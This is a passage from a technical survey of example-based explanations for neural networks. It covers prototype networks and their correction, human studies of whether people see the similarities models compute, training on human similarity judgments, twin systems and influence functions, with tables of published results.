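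The evidence was more consistent for a prototype associated with New Zealand. Replacing it with noise made "Zealand" less likely in all four test sentences, by 1 to 21 per cent.

A prototype's label can still be a poor guide to its effect. Yordanov and colleagues trained the model three times from different random starting points, and each time found a prototype that responded to text about COVID-19. In one version, disrupting this prototype lowered the probability of "COVID" by 8.5 per cent in a sentence about a new variant. In another, disrupting it raised the probability by 4.5 per cent in the same sentence and by 23 per cent in one about hospitals. Researchers therefore need an intervention to tell whether a prototype makes a word more or less likely, because the sentences that activate it show only what it responds to.

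The labels are also incomplete, and Yordanov and colleagues describe them as approximations. When they asked a language model to examine the ten sentences that activated each prototype most strongly, it found an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype.

### Correcting a prototype's label

Baniecki and Biecek suggest that concept bottleneck models may be safer than prototype networks. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "grey hair" or "metal", and then uses them to predict the answer. It has no prototypes that someone could swap for cars, but it may not detect what a concept's name describes.

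*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. Its model cuts an image into parts and compares each part with every prototype. A softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the model predicts a part's concepts by averaging the prototypes' lists, weighted by these shares. It then rounds each concept to yes or no and uses only these values to predict the answer.

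Suppose a part shows a handwritten 3, and two prototypes also look like a 3. One is wrongly labelled as a 1 and has a share of 0.6, and the other is labelled correctly and has 0.4. The model classifies the digit as a 1. Relabelling the first prototype as a 3 raises the probability of "3" to 1. Removing it has the same effect, because the second prototype's share rises to 1.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested both kinds of correction on images that each show two coloured digits. They gave each 3 in the training data a 30 per cent chance of being labelled as a 1, and each 4 the same chance of being labelled as an 8. Some prototypes picked up the wrong labels. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent on correctly labelled test images, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. A model trained on correct labels scored 99.2 per cent.

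This is stronger evidence of a causal role than the evidence from the language model, because someone who read the prototypes' labels could predict which way each correction would change the answer. The result follows partly from the design, since the model can only get from the image to the concepts through the prototypes. The errors were also easy to spot, because anyone can tell a 3 from a 1. The experiment doesn't show that people could find a wrong label on a subtle medical sign, or a prototype that relied on something they couldn't see.

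The design also keeps leakage out of the prototypes. The model computes each prototype's vector from the prototype's own picture, so the vector can't contain anything the picture lacks. This alone would not prevent a substitution like Baniecki and Biecek's, because their replacement vectors also came from real pictures. But anyone who checked would see that a picture of a car door labelled "black wing" was wrong.

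The guarantee is weaker for the bird photographs. Colamonaco and colleagues treated each photograph as a single part and gave the model vectors from another trained network instead of pixels, so a user could see which whole bird the model had matched, but not which of its features the vector had captured.

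## Whether people see the similarity the model computes

To correct a prototype, a person has to see what it matches. This is easy with handwritten digits, but someone comparing two patches of feathers may not see the similarity that produced a high score. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree and compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' scores.

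For HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies of 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. The studies covered four kinds of explanation, two of them heat maps, and mainly tested whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the studies of prototype networks, participants also rated how similar each matched region of a bird photograph looked to its prototype, without seeing the networks' scores.

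For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the two rise exactly in step and 0 means they are unrelated. ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable from one photograph to another, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings instead. Here, a negative correlation would mean agreement. The correlation was −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, but neither was statistically significant.

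The ProtoPNet result is weak evidence by itself. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are consistent with a comparison of only about ten data points. With ten points, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed moderate agreement between people and the network.

Every pair that participants rated was the network's closest match for that prototype in the photograph. The studies therefore show, at most, that people and networks rank these best matches differently, not that they would disagree about plainly different parts, such as a head and a foot. Still, Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993, close to the maximum of 1, to pairs that a person might not find alike at all. Their survey describes this gap between computed and perceived similarity as unresolved.

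### Comparing pairs instead of rating them

Davoodi and colleagues object to HIVE's rating scales because ratings are unreliable when people disagree about what each option means. One person's "somewhat similar" may be another's "not similar". The researchers also object to the rectangles HIVE used to mark each region. A rectangle can cover much more of the picture than the heat map does, so a match to the background may look like a match to the bird.

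In their own experiments, they outlined only the area where the heat map exceeded 70 per cent. They tested six prototype networks on photographs of birds, other animals and cars. For comparison, they added ACE, a method that groups similar pieces of images without classifying anything. Participants had to answer all seven practice questions correctly before they could take part.

In one experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the one that better marked an identifying part of the animal or car. In another, they saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region it had matched in a new photograph, and chose the match whose two regions were conceptually closer. Participants could also answer "both" or "none" in each experiment. Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that mattered most to each of the network's answers, to avoid testing matches that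 it had barely relied on.

| Method | Prototypes people accepted on their own (%) | Matches people found alike (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 |

People accepted fewer than half of each method's matches. The gap between how often prototypes made sense on their own and how often people accepted their matches was widest for TesNet and ProtoTree, whose prototypes nearly always made sense. A clear picture of a wing is therefore poor evidence that the network has matched it to something a person would call similar. Later designs did not generally improve on ProtoPNet, the first one. When participants had to choose between two matches, with no other option, they preferred ProtoPNet's 64 per cent of the time and TesNet's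 72 per cent, but the other four networks' only 44 to 52 per cent.

The question format may have lowered the figures for matches, because someone who found both matches passable might still have picked only the better one. But a very similar format produced 95 per cent for TesNet's prototypes, so the format can't account for most of the gap. A bigger limitation is the lack of a human benchmark, such as pairs of regions that a birdwatcher had matched. Without one, it is hard to know how high a good network could have scored.

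In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people a prototype and four regions of a new image, and asked which region the prototype corresponded to. Their network, also called DisParQ, assigns each location in an image to one of 1,024 learned prototypes and uses at most 16 of them per image. Participants picked the correct region 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for PIP-Net and 53 per cent for CFM, a network that links its concepts to words. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a match, they recognised about 59 per cent of DisParQ's matches and 37 per cent of CFM's.

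These figures are higher than Davoodi and colleagues', but the task is also easier, because a participant can pick out the head without knowing whether the network matched its colour, shape or texture.

### Two radiologists and a breast scan

None of these studies was designed for experts in the subject. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025) asked two experienced radiologists to assess a ProtoPNet that classified breast lesions as benign or cancerous. The network used tomosynthesis images, which combine X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture.

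The two radiologists scored 22 randomly chosen matches from 1 to 5 for how well each fitted their own idea of similarity. One gave a score of 3 or more to 14 matches and the other to 10, and the overall average was 2.85. They also rated the clinical relevance of five prototypes from each class. The benign prototypes averaged 3.4 and the malignant ones 1.9, and one radiologist scored every malignant prototype below 3. Their trust in 22 classifications, each shown with its five strongest prototypes, averaged 2.55.

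One radiologist said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs radiologists learn to read, but added that the computer "probably reads in a different grayscale". This interpretation is generous, because the network may have learned something irrelevant rather than a real sign that radiologists don't use, and the radiologist could not tell which from the pictures.

Two readers and 22 matches are too few to support a general conclusion, and the ratings have the weakness that Davoodi and colleagues criticise in HIVE. Berti and colleagues also had usable scans from only 101 patients, and their network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on benign and cancerous lesions) was only 70 per cent. A better network might have learned prototypes that the radiologists recognised. But the low scores for malignant prototypes still matter, because a radiologist would need those prototypes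 to check a diagnosis of cancer.

### Training a network on human judgments

One response is to teach the network what people find similar. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) did this with triplets in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. A person sees a reference image and two candidates and chooses the candidate that looks more like the reference, so no rating scale is needed. They collected 4,000 such judgments on butterflies and moths and 2,000 on chest X-rays, all from people recruited online.

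They then trained a network to classify images and match these judgments at the same time, by minimising a combined loss:

loss = λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × triplet loss

For each judgment, the triplet loss is

max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)

Here d is the distance between two images' vectors, r is the reference, a is the candidate the person chose and b is the other one. The loss is zero only if the chosen candidate is at least 1 closer to the reference than the other. If the chosen candidate is at a distance of 2.0 and the other at 1.5, the loss is 1.5. If training moves them to 1.2 and 2.4, the loss falls to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two goals, and Liu and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

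To test whether this helped people, they showed participants a new image and one example from each class, and asked which class the new image belonged to. Participants did not see the network's answer. Some saw the nearest examples according to the network with combined training, and some saw the nearest according to a network trained only to classify. Others saw examples picked at random.

| Examples shown | Correct, butterfly or moth (%) | Correct, pneumonia or normal (%) |
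|---|---|---|
| Nearest, combined training | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Nearest, classification only | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Random | 77.5 | 65.9 |

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. On X-rays, the examples from combined training raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points over the classifier's examples and by 13.2 points over random ones. On butterflies and moths, the gains were 34.8 and 17.8 points.

The ordinary classifier's examples were no better than random ones on X-rays and clearly worse on butterflies and moths, although the classifier was right more than 97 per cent of the time on both. It had learned to separate the classes without learning which members of a class look alike. High accuracy therefore doesn't make a network's nearest examples useful to people.

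It is less certain that the new examples helped because they looked more similar. In a separate test, participants saw the nearest example from each of the two networks, both from the predicted class, and chose the one that looked more like the new image. They chose the example from combined training 53.2 per cent of the time for butterflies and moths, which is barely significant, and 51.6 per cent of the time for X-rays, which is not significant. These small preferences don't explain such large gains in accuracy. Part of the benefit may have come from the example of the other class, which this test left out.

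The network was also only modestly accurate at predicting people's similarity judgments. On butterflies and moths, the version used with participants predicted 71 per cent of people's choices on test images, compared with 63 per cent for the ordinary classifier and 50 per cent for guessing. For the best X-ray version, Liu and colleagues report 60 per cent in one place and 72 per cent in another.

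Even so, it did much better than LPIPS, a standard automatic measure of how alike two images look, which predicted only about 55 per cent of the choices on butterflies and moths. Developers of prototype networks sometimes use LPIPS in place of human judges. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses it and a similar measure, DISTS, to show that its prototypes resemble the images they explain, but acknowledges that human judgments would be ideal. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that a good LPIPS score may be weak evidence of resemblance when all the images show the same kind of thing. Other developers do use human judges, but *ProDG* (2026) still has them answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

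### Persuasion without justification

To find examples that look similar more easily, a developer could leave the classifier unchanged, train a second network purely on human judgments, and use that network to choose the examples. Liu and colleagues warn that this "becomes persuasion rather than justification". The second network's examples might be convincing, but they would come from a measure of similarity that had no part in the prediction.

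Their own method uses one set of vectors for both purposes, so its examples at least reflect the representation used to produce the answer. But unlike ProtoPNet, which computes its answer from its prototypes, the classifier doesn't use those examples in its computation.

Liu and colleagues also tested a deliberately slanted selection of examples, which they don't recommend for real use. It paired the nearest example of the class the network predicted with the most distant example of the other class, to make the predicted class look like the obvious choice. With the combined training, participants' accuracy on X-rays rose from 79.1 to 90.0 per cent, because the network was usually right and the examples pushed them towards its answer. When the network was wrong, the same selection would have pushed them towards the mistake. This illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's point that better decisions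 by users are not evidence of a faithful explanation.

### Similarity on a larger scale

Recent work has tried to align general-purpose vision models with people, using far more data. Much of it relies on the odd-one-out task. A person sees three images and picks the one that doesn't belong, which implies that the other two are the most alike. The largest collection of these judgments, THINGS, contains 4.7 million from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). But the judgments cover only 1,854 images of objects.

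*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of vision models and people judging similarity differently. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most of the models tested picked the cat, because they relied more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

There are too few THINGS images to retrain a large model on them directly, because it would memorise them and lose other skills. Lampinen, Greff and their collaborators at Google DeepMind and several German institutes therefore first trained a small add-on to a large vision model on the THINGS judgments, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They used this "teacher" to produce millions of odd-one-out judgments on a million other images, a collection they call AligNet, and then trained other models on those judgments.

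The retrained models agreed with people substantially more often, including on a new set of human judgments. They were also better at learning a category from a single image and at handling unfamiliar kinds of images. So training a model to match human similarity judgments can improve its other abilities.

These results don't transfer directly to prototype explanations. AligNet mostly adjusts broad relations between whole objects. During training, the representations of two dogs of the same breed move closer together, and those of an owl and a truck move further apart. A ProtoPNet has to tell one sparrow from another by the bars on its wings, and the fact that both are birds doesn't help. A person who checks its explanation needs to see why two wing bars match, but people didn't have to make such judgments about parts in the odd-one-out task.

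A single distance may also be the wrong way to represent human similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence that human judgments of similarity are asymmetric and depend on context. People readily say that a portrait looks like its subject, but seldom that the subject looks like the portrait. The distance between two vectors, however, is the same in both directions. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can fit human judgments very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context, but ProtoPNet gives every dimension the same weight for every photograph.

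Researchers can reduce this problem by telling people which aspect to compare. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) used this approach with short videos of social scenes. Participants were told to "focus on what the people are doing" and pick the odd one out, and their judgments were used to train a video model. A prototype network for birds could use the same approach, with separate judgments about colour, shape and pattern, but users would still need to know which kind of similarity each match was based on.

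### Letting users correct a prototype

A developer can let users repair the prototypes that make no sense to them, instead of training on thousands of judgments in advance. *Personalized Interpretability*, by Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, introduces one such method, YoursProtoP. It builds on PIP-Net, whose prototypes sometimes mix different things, such as a bird's head and its wing.

The user looks at the patches that activate a prototype most strongly and sorts them into concept A, concept B or something else. The software then duplicates the prototype and trains the two copies on the user's labels, so that one responds to A and the other to B. It leaves the backbone and the other prototypes unchanged, and afterwards refits only the two copies' last-layer weights.

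Michalski and colleagues tested the method with 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. They used an automatic search to pick the ten prototypes in each network that seemed most mixed.

| Images | Prototypes users found mixed (%) | Split prototypes users found more consistent (%) | Agreement between users on the sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 |
| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 |
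| Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 |

Each session took six to ten minutes on average. The ratings after the split are probably too favourable to the method, since participants were judging corrections they had just made. A separate measure on birds doesn't have this problem. When the automatic search chose how to sort the patches, the share of a prototype's top patches showing its most common body part rose from 84 to 90 per cent, and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent.

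Splitting more prototypes lowered accuracy on computer-generated birds, where Michalski and colleagues could split many of them automatically. On pets, users agreed with each other on only half of the sorting decisions, perhaps because some prototypes mixed more than two things. Two users could therefore produce different networks, each with explanations that suited the person who had corrected it.

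YoursProtoP changes the prototypes that the network uses in its sum, whereas a second network that picks attractive examples does not. The explanation therefore still describes the network's calculation after the correction. But users correct only what they can see in the patches. If a wing prototype also responds to the water behind the duck, sorting the patches into heads and wings may leave that response in place.

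### When agreement and faithfulness conflict

An explanation can be faithful to the model even if it relies on a similarity that no person would accept, such as the match between the dog and the sun in the clip-art scenes. Examples chosen by a separate, human-like network would satisfy people but would not be faithful to the model.

Training one network to satisfy both goals brings them closer, but it doesn't guarantee that the network and the person rely on the same evidence. Suppose a trace of image compression changes one number in an image's vector by 0.1. This adds only 0.01 to the squared distance from an otherwise identical image, which would rarely change which of two candidates is closer. A network like Liu and colleagues' could therefore encode the compression and still match people's judgments almost perfectly. But if its classifier multiplied that number by 50, the compression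 would shift the total by 5, which could change the answer. Pardyl and colleagues similarly warn that even DisParQ concepts that look coherent to people may encode misleading correlations in the training data.

The two goals conflict when people attend to the wrong features. Liu and colleagues simulated this with pictures of invented insects whose species depended on head and body size, not on tail length or texture. In place of a human judge, they used a formula that compared insects by a weighted distance over the four features. When the formula weighted all four equally, it was right every time with the examples from combined training, compared with 93 per cent of the time with the classifier's examples. When it used only tail length and texture, training on its judgements made the examples worse. It was then right 60 per cent of the time with the examples from combined training, compared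 with 75 per cent with the classifier's.

Discarding the judgments that contradicted the correct labels removed this loss and brought the figure to 76 per cent. On the real X-rays, such judgments made up 20.7 per cent of the total. A judgment can contradict the labels only if the two candidates come from different classes, as about half of randomly drawn pairs would. So when lay people had to choose between a healthy and a diseased lung, they probably chose the wrong one about four times in ten, and a network that matched their judgments more closely would have learned these mistakes.

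Radiologists would give more accurate judgments, but they too would favour the signs they already know. If the unfamiliar malignant prototypes in Berti and colleagues' network had captured a real sign of cancer, radiologists would still have given an accurate display of that sign low scores. Training the network to agree with the radiologists would have raised those scores, but possibly by teaching it to ignore the sign.

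## Training cases retrieved to explain a decision

*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that similar cases are a natural explanation when a model decides by nearest neighbours, but that they can also accompany the predictions of other models. Most classifiers decide without comparing the input with stored examples, so what a retrieved case tells the user depends on how the software chose it. The software may look for cases that the model represents similarly to the input or for cases that changed the model during training, and the two searches often return different cases.

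### Nearest neighbours in latent space

The simplest method is the search that Lipton traced back to Caruana and colleagues, which finds the training cases that the network represents most like the new one. It compares vectors from the last hidden layer, just before the output. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, write the distance as

distance(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

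Here h(x) is the last hidden layer's vector for input x, and the bars mean the length of the difference between the two vectors.

A distance between raw pixels depends only on the data, so it would be the same for any model. Distance in the last hidden layer is more informative about the model because the model computes its output from that layer alone, so two cases with identical vectors there must get identical outputs. Cases with similar vectors usually get similar outputs, but the output layer's weights can magnify a small difference.

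An image's nearest neighbours in the network's representation space are the training cases that the network encodes most similarly. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier labels a photo of a mole as malignant, and the photo and its five nearest neighbours all include a ruler. A developer would have good reason to suspect that the network responds to rulers, and could test this by cropping the ruler out of the photo and classifying it again.

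Poché and colleagues list several weaknesses of explaining a decision with the nearest training case. If the training data are sparse near the new case, even the nearest one may be far away. The network may also give the two cases different answers, which makes the explanation confusing. As with prototypes, the user can't tell in what respect the network treats the cases as alike.

### Twin systems

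A twin system pairs a neural network with a separate program that retrieves cases. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) illustrates this with house prices. The network predicts a price from features such as size, location and number of rooms. The retriever explains the price by finding similar houses in the same data, using feature weights taken from the network. If location affects the network's prices more than floor space does, the retriever favours houses in similar locations.

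One way to obtain the weights is to set a feature to zero and record how much the network's predictions change on average. This gives the same weights for every house, which would be misleading if floor space mattered only in city centres. Kenny and Keane (2019) propose a method called COLE that avoids this by comparing contributions, in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight.

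Suppose a model's last hidden layer outputs two numbers, and its score for a class is 5 times the first plus 0.1 times the second.

| Case | Hidden layer | Contributions | Total | Distance by hidden layer | Distance by contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New case | 1, 2 | 5.0, 0.2 | 5.2 | | |
| P | 1, 6 | 5.0, 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0, 2 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A plain search in latent space would retrieve Q, although the network gives Q a very different total from the new case. COLE would retrieve P, because P differs from the new case only in a number that barely affects the total.

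Contributions are exact in this example because the last step is a weighted sum. Comparing the contributions of pixels or other raw inputs requires estimating them with a method that traces the output back through the network. Poché and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether such methods capture a network's internal process, and the same doubt applies to COLE.

Kenny and Keane judge a twin by how often the retrieved cases lead to the same prediction as the network. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), closer agreement counts as "credible evidence" that the twin has captured how the network decides. This evidence is weak because, as Rudin argued, two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. With COLE, some of the agreement also follows from arithmetic, since contributions add up to the total and cases with nearly equal contributions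 must have nearly equal totals. Kenny and Keane originally made a more modest claim, describing their approach as closer to justifying an output than to making the system transparent.

Keane and colleagues also extend the twin to other kinds of example. They imagine a farmer whose software predicts 23 tons of grass for next week. An ordinary retrieved case would be a past week with similar weather and fertiliser use, when the farm yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual example would show the prediction rising to 28 tons if the farmer doubled the fertiliser. One of their methods builds counterfactual examples from pairs of real cases that differ in at most two features but have different outcomes.

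Unlike the retrieved week, a counterfactual is a definite claim about the model, and anyone can check it by entering the changed values and reading the new prediction. The check covers only the model's behaviour, so a farmer who doubled the fertiliser might still not get the predicted 28 tons.

Keane and Kenny describe a network that read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The retrieved neighbours were training images labelled 0 that looked like a cursive 6. Keane and Kenny conclude that the network made a reasonable mistake because it had learned from such images. This is plausible, but the neighbours show only that the network represents the new digit and those images similarly. Showing that the images caused the mistake would require removing them, retraining the network and checking whether it still read the digit as a 0.

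### When no single case makes the difference

Removing cases can also be misleading. Suppose a simple program classifies a tumour by a vote among the five most similar past cases, of which four are malignant and one is benign. The program answers "malignant" and displays all five.

If someone deletes one of the malignant cases, the sixth most similar case takes its place. Even if that case is benign, the vote is still 3 to 2 for malignant. Deleting the benign case can't change the answer either. So none of the five displayed cases is a but-for cause, something without which the outcome would not have happened, even though together they are the whole basis of the decision. If someone deletes two of the malignant cases and the next two most similar cases are benign, the vote becomes 3 to 2 for benign.

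If a neural network made the decision instead, and the same five cases happened to be its nearest neighbours in latent space, the display would look the same. But, as in Lipton's example, deleting all five after training would not change the decision, and the display doesn't show what the decision would have been if the network had been trained without them.

A measure that records small changes can detect a case that contributes to a decision without being necessary for it. In the voting program, replacing one malignant case with a benign one cuts the lead from three votes to one but doesn't change the answer.

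### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate how a model's loss on a test case would change if one training case had been left out. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is higher the further the model's output is from the right answer. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method from statistics to neural networks.

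Training without each case in turn would give the answer directly, but it would take far too long. Koh and Liang instead use the approximation

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Its terms have the following meanings:

- n is the number of training cases. Each case supplies one nth of the average loss, so a single case usually matters less in a larger collection.
- ∇L(train) is the gradient of the loss on the training case. It lists how fast that loss would rise if each of the model's internal settings increased slightly. During training, the case pulls the settings in the opposite direction.
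- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves, like the matrix in Donnelly and colleagues' method. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is large in directions where the other training cases put up little resistance.
- ∇L(test) is the gradient of the loss on the test case. It converts the estimated change in the settings into a change in the test loss.

Suppose a model has one setting and 100 training cases, and H, the curvature of the average training loss, is 2. The loss gradient is −0.8 for one training case and −0.5 for the test case, so both losses would fall if the setting increased. Removing that training case would change the setting by about 0.01 × ½ × (−0.8) = −0.004. The test loss would then rise by about 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002, so the training case was helping. If its gradient had been +0.8, removing it would have lowered the test loss by the same amount. If H had been 0.2,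 the effect would have been ten times as large.

The formula does not require the two cases to look alike. Koh and Liang show this with a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. They trained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of each animal. Some of the training pictures that most helped it to recognise a particular fish were of dogs, and the network represented them very differently from the fish. A picture of a dog can help the network learn what is not a fish. In another test, on handwritten digits, many of the training images that made a correct answer less likely had the same label as the test image.

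The method can also trace an error to its source. Koh and Liang trained a simple model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether each would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model trained on the altered data wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training case. The model's weights were less revealing, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

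In this example, the influential patients resembled the test patient because all of them were children. A search for similar patients might also have found them, but it would not have shown how much more influence they had than the other patients.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

The formula's derivation assumes that the model's training loss has a single lowest point. Logistic regression, a simple classification model, meets this condition when training also penalises large weights. Koh and Liang removed training images of digits one at a time, retrained such a model after each removal, and found that the estimates closely matched the actual changes. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which doesn't meet the condition. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

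Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested networks of increasing depth on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs of objects. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed them one at a time and briefly trained the network further. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a middling loss.

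| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, middling loss | Objects, highest loss | Objects, middling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were good for the small network and poor for ResNet50, which is closer to the backbones in part-prototype networks. Each figure comes from a single test image, so the differences between neighbouring rows may not mean much. The results also depended on how the networks were trained. Those in the table were trained with a penalty on large weights. Without it, the small network's figure fell from 0.87 to 0.35, but ResNet18's figure on objects rose from 0.42 to 0.69.

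On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried, but here they also doubted the measured effects. When they trained the network a little longer on the full training set, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million training images. The low correlations may therefore reflect noise in the measured effects as well as bad estimates.

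### What the estimates approximate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of the mismatch. They separated it into five parts. Two are errors in the calculation: the formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line, and the software only approximates H⁻¹. The other three arise because the formula and the retraining test answer different questions:

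- A network that starts training from scratch may settle on quite different settings from one that starts from the finished model. The formula considers only small changes to the finished model.
- To make H invertible, the software adds a term called damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the finished model's settings.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. Training again without one case then also brings changes that come merely from training for longer.

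Bae and colleagues found that these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch in every network they examined. They therefore defined the quantity that the estimates do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is computed by changing the finished network to do worse on one training case, while penalising any change in its other predictions or in its settings. The table shows the rank correlations between influence estimates and each kind of test for handwritten digits.

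| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates had almost no relation to the results of retraining from scratch, but they matched the PBRF well for most networks. The retraining figures are lower than those of Basu and colleagues partly because Bae and colleagues removed 20 training cases at random, and most random cases have tiny effects that are hard to rank. Basu and colleagues also found that, in their small network, the estimates were much less accurate for cases of modest influence than for the most influential ones. An explanation would normally show only the most influential cases, so testing on random cases is stricter than necessary.

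Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without a case. Whether that is enough depends on the user's purpose. A developer hunting for mislabelled training data needs to know which cases strongly influence the finished model, and the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) measures this. A patient who asks whether the diagnosis would have been different without a certain hospital's records is asking about retraining, for which the estimates for deep networks are poor evidence. The effect of removing a whole hospital's records is also harder to estimate than that of removing a single case, because Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation grew sharply as they removed more training cases at once.

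Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the cause of this fragility remained unclear, and they examined the procedures earlier researchers had used to validate influence estimates.

### Tracing the outputs of language models

The only language models Bae and colleagues tested had two layers. The problem is harder for large language models, because retraining one even once without a given passage is extremely expensive. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a faster approximation of H⁻¹ to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages for a small model often shared words with its output, while those for the largest model were more often related in theme. The estimated influence also fell to almost zero when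 the key phrases in a training passage came in the opposite order from the test sentence. Since the researchers could not retrain the largest models, they checked the approximation against the PBRF on smaller ones.

Later work on text found the same gap between similarity and influence. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the training text of an 8-billion-parameter model for the sources of its factual answers. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that made the answer more likely when the model trained on them for one more step. A passage that states the answer can help someone check whether the answer is true, but may not be what led the model to give it.

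*OLMoTrace* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a simpler method, searching trillions of words of training text for exact matches with a model's output. Its developers warn users not to read the matching documents as causes of the output. The search can show that a phrase was in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without a particular document. If the phrase appeared in thousands of documents, deleting any one of them might change nothing, as with the tumour vote.

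### Testing whether retrieved cases make sense

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing a training case to explain a prediction. They applied three tests, which they regard as minimal requirements.

The test of faithfulness compares a trained network with an untrained one whose weights are random. The retrieval method ranks all the training cases by their relevance to the same input, once for each network. If the two rankings are very similar, they depend little on what the trained network learned.

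The other two tests concern plausibility. One requires the chosen case to belong to the class that the network predicted, since "this is a cat because that dog looks similar" makes no sense. The other requires the case to come from the same subclass as the input. If a network has learned only to separate animals from vehicles, the best example for a cat should be another cat, not a frog. The table shows some of the results, with scores from 0 to 1.

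| How the method chooses a case | Depends on training? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | no | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Distance across all hidden layers | no | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Influence function | yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence | yes | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Angle between gradients | yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |

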